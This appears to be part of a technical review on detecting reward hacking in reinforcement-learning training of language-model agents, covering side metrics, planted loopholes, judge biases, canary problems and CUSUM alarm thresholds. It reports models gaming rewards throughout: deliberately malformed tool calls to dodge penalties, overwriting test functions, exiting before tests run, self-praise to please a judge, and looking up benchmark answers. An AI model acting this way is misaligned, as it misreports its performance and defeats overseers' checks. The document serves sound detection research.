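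Long runs are a weak warning sign for coding agents. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites earlier research in which longer and more variable runs were often associated with failure. Harder tasks probably cause both the extra steps and many of the failures, so run length is most informative when engineers compare attempts at the same task.

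### Repeated and malformed calls

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide the best data on how these faults relate to accuracy. They trained two search agents, rewarding only exact-match answers, and checked each rollout for three faults: no search, a repeated query, and an invalid search such as a blank query or a broken tag. The 3-billion-parameter agent answered 19.8% of questions correctly in rollouts with at least one fault and 52.0% in the rest. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 17.4% and 56.9%.

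The faults may not have caused all of these large differences, because an agent that faces a very obscure question is more likely both to repeat itself and to be wrong. Among rollouts in which the agent failed to retrieve the answer, only a third of the smaller agent's and a fifth of the larger agent's had any of the three faults, so a low fault rate doesn't mean that an agent searches well.

A rise in invalid tool calls can be a reward hack, though it usually looks like a technical problem. When training Composer, Jackson and colleagues originally threw away examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to write one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, so it never received a negative reward for that task. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

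The same thing can happen wherever the training software discards some rollouts. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks and makes a malformed call in 20 of those failures. If the software drops those 20 rollouts, the recorded success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, instead of 60%. Engineers should count malformed calls before any filtering and compare their frequency on easy and hard tasks. Accidental formatting errors should appear on both, though more often in long rollouts, while deliberate ones should be concentrated on tasks the agent would fail.

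Metrics for agents that use tools should separate the agent's mistakes from infrastructure failures. Otherwise, an hour-long search server outage would look like a sudden change in the policy. *GAMEGO* (2026), which trains agents to build video games, keeps infrastructure failures in their own category instead of counting them as model errors.

### Whether the answer depends on the evidence

An agent can search and still guess the answer. Verma measured grounding by comparing the words of the answer with the retrieved passages. This measure is easy to compute, but it can overstate or understate grounding. If the answer is "1987" and a passage mentions 1987 in another context, the answer looks supported. If the agent correctly adds two figures from different passages, the total may not appear in either, so the answer looks unsupported.

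*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *tool-call hacking* for cases where an agent earns a high reward by making proper calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. The paper describes a direct test for this, in which researchers change the retrieved text and see whether the agent's reasoning changes with it. In the paper's version, the agent first states whether the evidence was helpful, "yes" or "no". The researchers then replace the passages it cited with unrelated ones and measure how far the probability of "yes" falls.

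They used this test in the reward, so it wasn't a side metric in their experiments. Engineers could instead swap the passages in a sample of rollouts from each checkpoint and record how often the final answer changes. If the answer changed in 150 of 200 rollouts at an early checkpoint but changes in only 40 of 200 now, the agent has started to rely on something else. That might be reasonable, since an agent that has learned a fact should ignore an irrelevant passage. The test is therefore most informative on questions the model cannot answer without tools.

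*HiPRAG* (2025) checks each step separately. To find unnecessary searches, the agent answers the same query again without the retrieved text, and another model compares the two answers. If they are equivalent, the search counts as unnecessary. To find missing searches, a verifier model checks the facts in the steps where the agent did not search. These checks are more precise than a word comparison, but they need extra model calls for every step, and the verifier's mistakes make the results less accurate.

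Ma and colleagues also track how evenly an agent uses its tools. If $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$, and there are $K$ tools, the measure is

$$\tilde H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i$$

The normalized entropy of an agent's tool calls is 1 if the agent uses all the tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. With four tools, an agent that sends 97% of its calls to one tool and 1% to each of the others scores about 0.12.

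This measure fell during training for an agent rewarded only for format and correct answers, and Ma and colleagues regard the fall as a sign of tool-call hacking. The measure alone doesn't support that inference, because an agent will also score low if it has learned that web search is the best tool for most of the questions. A low score is stronger evidence of hacking when the agent keeps using the same tool on tasks that clearly need another.

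### Actions outside the task

Some shortcuts leave evidence in places the agent had no reason to visit. The US standards agency NIST summarizes several cases that evaluators found in 2025. Models changed tests or scoring code, or got access to the answers used to check their work. Agents on SWE-bench Verified used the project's history to find information about later versions of the software. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models looking up benchmark questions online. When it blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the answers, performance fell by about 15%.

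To catch these cases, engineers need a record of what the agent read as well as what it changed. An agent that finds the official fix in a project's history still edits exactly the files it should, so a count of modified test files stays at zero. Engineers can log every file opened, website contacted and software package installed, then compare the log with what the task requires.

Listing what is allowed works better than listing known cheats. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that even the most careful evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut. A rule that flags every website outside an approved set will catch an unfamiliar answer site, but it will also flag harmless visits. Engineers should therefore read the flagged rollouts before calling them hacks. The agent described earlier that deleted a testing script, for example, was cleaning up after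 solving the problem.

The outcome score can also hide serious harm. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) notes that benchmarks for web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. A count of forms submitted or messages sent would distinguish the two agents.

### Why averages hide trouble

Suppose an agent normally makes between 2 and 8 calls per task, averaging 4. Then, in 1% of rollouts, it finds a file with the answers and needs only one call. In a different run, 1% of rollouts get stuck in a loop of 40 calls. With 1,000 rollouts in each case, the numbers would be as follows.

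| | Normal | 1% find the answers | 1% get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average calls | 4.00 | 3.97 | 4.36 |
| Fewest calls | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Most calls | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Rollouts outside the range 2–8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the number of calls has a standard deviation of 1.5, the average has a standard error of about 0.05, so nobody would notice the fall of 0.03. The rise of 0.36 would be visible, but it would look as though the agent was making slightly more calls on every task. Counting the rollouts outside the normal range reveals both problems.

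Percentiles help, but engineers have to choose them according to the share of rollouts a problem might affect. The 95th percentile is the value that 95% of rollouts stay at or below, so it hardly reacts to a change in the top 1%, and even the 99th may barely move. A shortcut that saves work lowers the count, so engineers need low percentiles as well. A sensible set for each count is the 1st, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles, plus the number of rollouts outside the normal range. The 99th percentile of 200 rollouts depends on about two of them, so it is worth combining rollouts from several training steps.

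*GAMEGO* reports seven percentiles, from the 10th to the 99th, and splits its tasks into groups of 13, 40 and 71. The breakdown is useful, but with only 13 tasks, the 99th percentile is nearly the same as the largest value.

Real cheating can be rarer than 1%. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of its logs for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and at least 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 rollouts has a 37% chance of containing no examples. Engineers would need about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This is a strong reason to run simple counts on every rollout and save more intensive checks for the unusual ones.

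Averages across task types can be just as misleading. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Spurious Tool Use*, 2026) trained an agent on factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and math problems, which don't. They put a meaningless tag that mentioned a web index in front of every factual question, then tested the agent on grade-school math problems with and without the tag. The agent searched on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the untagged ones, although accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% and 84.4%.

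Suppose a test set is half factual questions, on which the agent always searches, and half math problems, of which 5% carry the tag. The tag raises the search rate on math from 0.9% to about 2.9%, more than tripling it, but the rate across the whole set rises only from 50.5% to 51.4%. Engineers should therefore plot tool calls separately for each type of task. The comparison with and without the tag also shows that the tag caused the searches, because it holds the question constant.

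### Microsoft's measurements after tool use

The same problem affects metrics of the training process. Microsoft's engineering account *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (January 2026) describes long training runs in which loss, reward, entropy and average KL divergence stayed steady while training was becoming unstable. KL divergence averages a log ratio, $r$, over tokens. The engineers plotted the 95th percentile of $|r|$ separately for text written before and after the agent had used a tool. It grew steadily in the text written after tool use, but stayed fairly stable or fell in the text written before.

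Microsoft's explanation is that tools return text the reference policy would rarely have produced, so the agent faces unfamiliar situations where the reference policy gives the agent's next tokens very low probabilities. The noise in the updates grows with the average of the squared probability ratio, which a few tokens can dominate. If 99% of tokens have a ratio of 1 and the other 1% have a ratio of 10, the average square is 1.99 and the rare tokens contribute about half of it, but the average size of $r$ is only 0.023.

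Splitting the data by whether a token follows a tool call makes a small tail of large $r$ values easier to see. Suppose 10% of tokens follow a tool call, and 20% of those have a very large $r$. They make up only 2% of all tokens, so the overall 95th percentile misses them. But they are 20% of the tokens after tool calls, so the 95th percentile for that group is very large.

The account describes unstable training, not reward hacking. The engineers reproduced the pattern only in small, short experiments and do not claim that the sizes or the exact order of events will hold elsewhere. The tail stopped growing when they restricted what the tools could return, which supports their explanation. If this tail grows, the tool outputs and the size of the updates are the first things to check. Reading rollouts for signs of cheating is a better response when the number of calls, the websites visited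 or the grounding of the answers has changed.

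## Testing a metric against planted hacks

A metric can look well chosen and still fail to reveal a hack. For example, Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained both honest models and models that copied leaked answers, and found that reasoning length changed about as much in the honest models as in the hacking ones. Engineers can test any side metric in the same way before they rely on it.

The test compares two groups of training runs. In one group, the environment contains a loophole that the engineers planted or already know about. In the other, they close the loophole and keep the starting model, prompts, settings and number of steps the same. Because they know the loophole, they can write an exact check for answers that use it. The runs with the loophole closed show how the metric moves when the model is only learning the task.

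*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a paper on the wider misbehaviour that can follow from reward hacking, used this design. It trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with two loopholes: a program could exit before any test ran, or it could recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. It trained control models in the same environment with the loopholes patched. Each condition had four or five training runs, because runs differ by chance.

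The two groups also need problems of the same difficulty. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on math problems, with other language models judging its answers. After they planted hacks in the starting model, hacking took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. Many metrics would differ between those hacked runs and the easy ones, including some that differed only because the problems were harder.

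### Detection rate, false alarm rate and lead time

Three numbers summarize the result. The *detection rate* is the share of hacked runs in which the alarm goes off before visible damage to the intended goal. The *false alarm rate* is the share of clean runs in which it goes off at all. The *lead time* is the time from the alarm to the visible damage, and it is negative if the alarm comes after the damage.

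The table shows ten invented pairs of runs, with each run 200 steps long. The two runs in a pair use the same random seed, which fixes the order of the problems and other random choices.

| Pair | Damage (loophole open) | Alarm (loophole open) | Lead time | Alarm (loophole closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 62 | 28 | none |
| 2 | 95 | 75 | 20 | none |
| 3 | 88 | 81 | 7 | none |
| 4 | 102 | none | – | none |
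| 5 | 110 | 70 | 40 | none |
| 6 | 85 | 97 | −12 | none |
| 7 | 92 | 66 | 26 | 140 |
| 8 | 99 | 30 | 69 | 31 |
| 9 | 104 | 88 | 16 | none |
| 10 | 97 | none | – | none |

The alarm came before the damage in seven of the ten hacked runs, so the detection rate is 70%. It went off in two of the ten clean runs, so the false alarm rate is 20%. The seven timely alarms had a median lead time of 26 steps.

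Pair 8 had the longest lead time, but its alarm went off at almost the same step whether or not the loophole was open, so something other than the hack probably triggered it. If that alarm doesn't count, the detection rate is 60% and the median lead time is 23 steps.

Ten runs of each kind also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 93% for the detection rate and about 3% to 56% for the false alarm rate. Even a metric with an actual false alarm rate of 26% would have a 5% chance of raising no alarm in ten clean runs, so a perfect record on those runs would not establish that the rate is low.

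The share of alarms that are correct in a test like this doesn't carry over to ordinary training. Here, 78% of the alarms that were either timely or false (seven of nine) came from hacked runs, but half of the runs were hacked by design. If only one ordinary run in ten ends in a hack, the share falls to 28%.

Lead time depends on what counts as damage. In Verma's runs, the number of turns spiked about fifteen steps before the reward fell, but this was early warning of a collapse in training, not of a hack. Lyu and colleagues date a hack from the first of two consecutive evaluations in which its share of answers is at least five percentage points above its starting level. Other researchers wait until half of all rollouts are hacks. The same alarm could easily be late by Lyu's definition and early by the 50% one, so engineers should fix the definition and the alarm threshold before looking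 at the results.

### A model that overwrites its own tests

One open-source environment for this kind of test uses medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The software checks each program the model writes by calling a function that contains the tests. When the loophole is open, a program can define its own function with the same name, which replaces the real one. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it.

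The policy, Qwen3-4B, replaced the tests or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers before training. It was then trained with GRPO for 200 steps and found the loophole after about 80 to 100. By the end, about 79% of its answers to separate evaluation problems passed only the tests that the model had written. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. Models trained with the loophole closed hacked almost 0% of the time.

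In some runs, the model replaced the tests while still solving the problem, and later stopped solving it. A metric that reacts to the replaced tests could therefore give a warning before any test of correctness does.

A fair test uses metrics that engineers would choose without knowing about the hack, such as program length, the number of functions per program, or the words whose frequency has changed most.

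In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on LeetCode tasks with two loopholes. They used 33 training recipes, varying the model's size, the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

Onset varied considerably, even between runs of the same recipe. When the researchers used five runs to estimate the median onset of five others, their estimates were off by about 24% on average. For a hack that starts around step 90, that is an error of about 21 steps, as large as many useful lead times. Engineers should therefore calculate lead time separately for each run instead of subtracting the average alarm step from the average onset.

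A model that hacked more before training didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. More attempts per problem sped up hacking, as did moving from easy problems to hard ones. A lead time measured with one training recipe may therefore be wrong for another.

Deng and colleagues plan to release the step-by-step records, which would let others calculate side metrics for these runs without training anything. Training the 325 runs took around 9,000 GPU hours, or about 28 each, so a test with ten open and ten closed runs would take roughly 550. The LeetCode environment can also be used to test countermeasures such as penalizing hacking or screening out hacked answers.

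### Biases planted in a judge

A loophole in a coding test is easy to define, but many rewards come from a language model that judges open-ended answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces *CHERRL*, a test bed for such rewards. One judge scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge checks for a planted feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds it. An answer that scores 0.6 on the rubric and contains self-praise therefore earns 1.1, more than an answer that scores 0.8 without it.

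Training uses the combined reward, but the researchers record the two parts separately, which lets them see when the bonus grows while quality stalls or falls. To check the first judge, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps themselves. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They trained Qwen3-4B with four planted preferences on two kinds of task. The table shows the step at which each hack began.

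| Planted preference | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Polite closing phrases | never | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed format | 301 | never |

Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on the medical benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted preference raised it to 47.4.

How soon the model exploited a planted feature depended partly on how common that feature already was in good answers compared with bad ones. Early in training, polite closing phrases were about as common in good medical answers as in bad ones, and the model exploited them quickly. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and the model took hundreds of steps longer to exploit it. This fits the covariance argument, since training on quality alone would have favoured answers without self-praise.

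Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested several automated detectors that could read the training logs but not the separate scores. The best was an agent that compared early and late answers, ran its own calculations and then examined the steps where behaviour seemed to change. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step's answers in isolation, raised no alarm in three of the six hacked runs.

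However, the researchers scored the detectors only on those six hacked runs, so the false alarm rate is unknown. In the medical run with self-praise, a detector built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku placed the start of the hack at step 158 and attributed it to growing answer length. The self-praise hack began 302 steps later, so the detection was more likely a false alarm than an early warning. The researchers could have estimated the false alarm rate by also scoring the detectors on the two settings in which no hack appeared and on the runs without a planted bias.

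Lyu and colleagues planted hacks in the policy instead of the judge. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept as correct, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". Their starting model gave only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses, and three control runs from a model without planted hacks showed no hacking in 300 steps. They therefore planted the hacks by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones.

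A pattern's *exposure* is the number of times per step that the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is rewarded 60% of the time has an exposure of $256\times0.04\times0.6\approx6.1$. In all 12 main runs in which hacking took hold, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time before it took hold.

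These experiments also included two judges that served as checks. One was built to accept any answer outside the required format and led to hacking from step 150, which showed that the set-up could register a hack. The other was almost never fooled and led to no hacking. A metric is unreliable if it stays flat with the first judge or raises alarms with the second.

### Evaluator stress tests

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, a paper in the ACL Findings, tested a detector that rewrites answers and scores them again. It changes an answer's format while keeping the content, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and measures how far the judge's score falls ($\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$). It also paraphrases or shortens the content while keeping the format, and measures that fall too ($\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$).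 The detector then calculates

$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If removing the headers costs an answer 1.2 points and rewriting the content costs 0.4, $G$ is 0.75. The detector flags answers above 0.6. The ratio is hard to interpret if rewriting raises the score, because one of the terms is then negative.

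The researchers combined this test with two other signals and tried the resulting detector on 1,200 human-labelled examples. About 74% of the answers it flagged were cases of gaming the judge, and it flagged about 79% of all such cases. Answer length alone did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.534. This is strong evidence against using length alone to identify individual gamed answers, though average length could still reveal a change across a whole run.

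The detector flagged 6.2% of legitimate answers, but the chance of a false alarm over a whole run can be much higher. Suppose engineers score 50 answers at each of ten checkpoints and raise an alarm when more than 10% of the answers at a checkpoint are flagged. If each legitimate answer has an independent 6.2% chance of being flagged, a checkpoint without hacking has about a 9% chance of causing a false alarm, and a run of ten such checkpoints has about a 60% chance of causing at least one.

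The paper reports that the alarm came a median of three checkpoints before people could notice a decline in quality. In its examples, the alarm came at checkpoint 3 or 4, but under its instructions the first five checkpoints are for calibration and raise no alarms. An engineer who followed those instructions would have had less warning or none.

Akter and colleagues also report results for games and simulated robots. Their detectors caught 82% of hacks, and 78% of the alarms were correct, the same percentages as in Shihab's earlier study of 15,247 episodes. They explain that both percentages come from only 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled. For the rest, they relied on agreement among their own detectors, which can't show whether the detectors are right.

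### Canary problems and rare exploits

The AI research group EleutherAI built a test bed called *djinn*, with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own faulty checker, and a secure checker shows whether a program really works. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes adding some easily hackable problems to the evaluation set as *canaries*. Training can't reward the model for hacking them there, and engineers would watch for a rise in the share it hacks.

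A canary can reveal that a model has learned to hack even if nobody knows which loophole it found in training, but only if hacking spreads from one exploit to another. That varies between models. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, GPT-OSS 20B used unfamiliar exploits in about 25% of cases without being asked to look for them. Qwen3 32B did so in under 5%, although both models found about 35% of the exploits when asked. A model like Qwen3 32B might therefore hack its training problems but not exploit most of the canaries.

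EleutherAI first tried to produce hacking through reinforcement learning, mainly with the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that the faulty checker missed. Engineers who count such programs as hacks will underestimate a good metric, because it should not flag them.

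In later work, EleutherAI tried to estimate how likely a model is to use an exploit while exploits are still too rare to count. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit, then check whether the model goes on to use it. To correct for how unlikely the model was to write those words by itself, they count each successful exploit as $p/q$, where $p$ is the probability that the model would have written the opening and $q$ is the probability that the method supplies it. For example, an exploit that follows an opening with $p=1/10{,}000{,}000$ and $q=1/1{,}000$ counts as 0.0001 of an exploit.

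At early checkpoints, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. The openings contained reasoning about exploits, but most early exploits seemed accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. Later, when the model exploited problems often, that share fell to 16.7%. Any metric based on suspicious reasoning could miss the start of a hack for the same reason.

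The trend was more useful than the estimates themselves. Over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit became common from ten in which it didn't. But this was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges, because most of the negative cases came from models trained on completely different data. The models also learned the exploits by fine-tuning on examples, so the result doesn't show that the method would work during reinforcement learning.

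### How far a pass generalizes

Researchers plant hacks that a model can find with the compute available, so these hacks tend to be quick and crude. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) lets its model edit the system that grades it, which the paper says makes hacking easy to observe but does not represent how companies normally set up coding systems. Lyu and colleagues likewise warn that their planted patterns do not model hacks that emerge spontaneously.

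Some of these hacks are so crude that engineers would notice them without any metric. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, runs finished in 2.7 hours when a worthless pattern took over, because the answers became so short. The other runs took 5.5 to 7 hours. If a length metric detects such a hack, that does not show it would detect a model that writes full-length answers with fabricated evidence.

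Akter and colleagues collected 450 examples of confident false statements, agreement with the user and made-up citations. Their formatting test caught only 12% to 18% of these, compared with 76% of the hacks that depended on format. Tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores caught 67% to 71% of the 450 examples, but this requires human grading, which side metrics are meant to reduce.

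How quickly a planted hack spreads, as well as how subtle it is, affects how easily a metric can detect it. In CHERRL's medical run with planted words, the share of top-scoring answers that used the trick rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. In the instruction-following run with a planted format, it took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. If an alarm compared each reading with the one 20 steps earlier, the difference would be at least 40 percentage points in the medical run but only about 1.4 in the other, which could easily be noise.

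Crude hacks are worth planting because a metric's failure to detect them is informative, even though success proves little. If a metric stays flat while 79% of a model's answers overwrite the tests, it has little chance of revealing the same hack in 2% of answers, so engineers can reject it for that purpose after a few runs that use little compute.

If a metric misses a planted hack, the failure is evidence only about that kind of hack. Answer length might miss overwritten tests but still reveal padding. More elaborate hacks are not always harder to detect. The monitor that Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested caught the use of leaked answers more often when the prompt disguised them as calculations.

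Engineers can make the test harder by weakening the planted hack. In CHERRL's medical run with planted words, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3. Repeating the test with smaller bonuses and different kinds of hack would show where a metric stops giving useful warning.

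## Setting alarms and deciding what they mean

A side metric that detects planted hacks can't raise an alarm in an ordinary run until engineers have decided what range is normal and how large a deviation should trigger the alarm. They should decide both before training starts, because someone who sets the threshold during the run can easily find reasons to wait longer. Verma gives the same advice for training dashboards in general, and reports that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks.

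### Building a baseline

Engineers usually express a reading as a number of standard deviations from normal:

$$z_t=\frac{x_t-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $x_t$ is the metric at check $t$, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the average and standard deviation of the baseline readings. All readings should come from a fixed list of prompts that training doesn't use.

The baseline should also cover several runs with different random seeds, because repeated runs of one recipe can differ a lot, as Deng and colleagues found for when hacking began. Suppose four clean runs average 391, 400, 405 and 412 tokens per answer over the same early steps, and the readings within each run have a standard deviation of 6. A reading of 420 is three standard deviations above the overall average of 402 if engineers count only the variation within a run, but about 1.7 if they also count the differences between runs.

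The baseline can also change with the step number. If answers in clean runs grow from 400 to 500 tokens over 200 steps, the baseline at step 200 should be 500 tokens.

The first run in a new environment has no clean runs to compare with, so its baseline has to come from an early stretch of the same run. Engineers should read some rollouts from that stretch before trusting the baseline, and keep the stretch short. In the six hacked runs of Wang, Hao and colleagues, a baseline from the first 60 steps would have been clean every time, but one from the first 100 would have included the start of two hacks.

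But a short stretch gives a less precise baseline. With 20 readings, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 16%. If it is 16% too low, an alarm set at three standard deviations will go off by chance about once in 85 checks instead of once in 370.

Engineers should then keep the baseline fixed. A rolling average would rise with the readings during a slow hack, so the latest reading would never look unusual.

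### How many false alarms to expect

Alarms are commonly set at three standard deviations from the mean. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of them fall outside that range by chance. That is about one in 370, the figure given in *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP.

At that rate, a team that tracks 20 metrics and checks each of them 100 times should expect $2{,}000\times0.0027\approx5.4$ false alarms in a run where nothing is wrong. If the checks were independent, fewer than one such run in 200 would have no false alarms. Some metrics move together, such as answer length and the number of list items. This doesn't change the expected total, but it makes false alarms cluster, so five alarms at one checkpoint may be a single coincidence.

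Moving the line to 3.5 standard deviations would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about 0.9. But this also assumes a normal distribution, and counts of rare events often have long tails. Without that assumption, as many as one reading in nine can lie three or more standard deviations from the average, which would mean up to 222 alarms. A safer method is to replay the alarm rule on clean runs and adjust the line until the number of false alarms is tolerable. If only a few rollouts are likely to go wrong, the alarm should track a high or low percentile of the metric across rollouts, because the average would barely move.

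Another option is to raise an alarm only when a reading stays past its threshold. Verma recommends intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps, and treats a KL divergence above roughly 0.5 as too far from the reference model. These are starting values from one author's experience, and Verma tells readers to measure their own. The entropy rule is meant to catch a collapse in training, so it may do little to detect a hack.

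### Catching a slow drift

A slow hack may never push a single reading past the line. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations instead of judging each one separately:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k),\qquad S_0=0$$

The alarm goes off when $S$ exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting $k$ at each check pulls the sum back towards zero when the readings are normal. The sum can't go below zero, so a long run of normal readings doesn't cancel out the start of a real shift. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift the engineer wants to detect, so $k=0.5$ suits a shift of one standard deviation. This sum detects only rises, so engineers run a second one with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$ to detect falls.

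The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with 15 readings, in which the true average rises by 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth reading. No reading is as far as three standard deviations from normal, but the CUSUM with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$ raises an alarm at the twelfth.

| Reading | $z$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (shift begins) | 1.95 | 1.59 |
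| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 (alarm) | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The sum can also give a rough date for the shift. Bourazas dates it to the check just after the last one at which $S$ was zero. In the textbook example, $S$ was last zero at the first reading, so this rule would date the shift to the second. That is six readings too early, because a few readings before the shift were high by chance and had raised the sum.

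The sum detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation sooner than a simple threshold does. After such a shift, each check adds 0.5 to the sum on average, so the sum takes about ten checks to reach 5. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a reading has to be at least two standard deviations above its new average to raise an alarm, which happens 2.3% of the time, or about once in 44 checks. The table gives the textbook's averages for both methods when they are set to detect both rises and falls.

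| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Checks until alarm, threshold of 3 | Checks until alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A simple threshold detects shifts larger than about 2.5 standard deviations faster than a CUSUM does, so the textbook and Bourazas both describe running the two together. However, over 20 metrics and 100 checks, the CUSUM adds about 4.3 false alarms to the 5.4 from the threshold.

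Making the CUSUM stricter delays detection only slightly. An approximation that Bourazas gives implies that raising $h$ from 5 to about 6.4 would reduce those 4.3 false alarms to about one, while detecting a shift of one standard deviation would take 13 checks instead of 10. To get the same reduction from a simple threshold, engineers would have to move it to about 3.5 standard deviations, and detecting a one-standard-deviation shift would then take about 160 checks.

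A delay of ten checks is short only if the checks are frequent. With one check every ten steps, the alarm would come about 100 steps after the shift, which would be too late for a hack that spreads as fast as the planted words did in the medical run of Wang, Hao and colleagues. Counts that take almost no compute should therefore run at every step.

All these figures assume that successive readings are independent. In training they usually aren't, because each checkpoint starts from the one before. A harmless fluctuation can last for several checks, and the CUSUM adds it up as if it were a real shift. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM that should raise a false alarm once every 200 checks raises one every 38 checks if each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one.

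The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors. This restores the false alarm rate but makes the test less sensitive, because a lasting shift soon becomes part of the prediction. With a correlation of 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation would take about 30 checks to detect instead of about 10. Engineers who have several clean runs can instead apply the CUSUM to the original readings and choose $h$ by replaying those runs.

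### What an alarm can establish

An alarm shows that the policy's behaviour has changed, but the change may not be hacking. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (Roussel, 2026) tested whether records of an old policy's behaviour could help distinguish hacking from benign changes.

In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a secret word. After each guess, a green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. Roussel used a flawed reward that gave more points for yellow tiles than for green ones. The true score was higher when a policy solved the game sooner. A policy counted as hacked if its reward was higher and its true score lower than those of a shared starting model.

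Seven attempts to produce a hacked policy through reinforcement learning failed. Roussel then produced one by training the model to imitate scripted players that collected yellow tiles.

The first alarm used records of 2,000 games by a faithful policy. For each game, Roussel calculated how likely the new policy was to make the same guesses, divided by how likely the old one was. This ratio is the game's weight, $w_i$. The *effective sample size*, as a share of all $n$ games, is

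$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The first signal is 1 if the two policies play identically and close to 0 if a handful of games carry nearly all the weight. Roussel set the alarm at 0.05 in advance. The second signal was the share of the new policy's guesses that the old policy would have made with a probability of only about 0.1% each.

| New policy | Effective sample size | Guesses the old policy would almost never make |
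|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed reward but not hacked | 0.48 | 2% |
| Worse player | 0.12 | 12% |
| Much better player | 0.03 | 1% |
| Three hacked policies | 0.00 | 15–16% |
| Higher reward, same true score | 0.00 | 12% |

The effective sample size raised an alarm for all three hacked policies, but it also raised one for the much better player and missed the worse player. Separating the better player from the hacked policies required the second signal. The better player's games looked very different overall from the old policy's, but its word choices were still plausible under the old policy.

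The last row makes the second signal harder to interpret. Roussel at first classified this policy as hacked, then withdrew the result because two repeats found almost no change in the true score. The policy's 12% is well above the 5% that Roussel gives as the highest value for a harmless policy. The policy had learned to collect extra reward without playing any better, so whether it is an exception depends on the definition of a hack.

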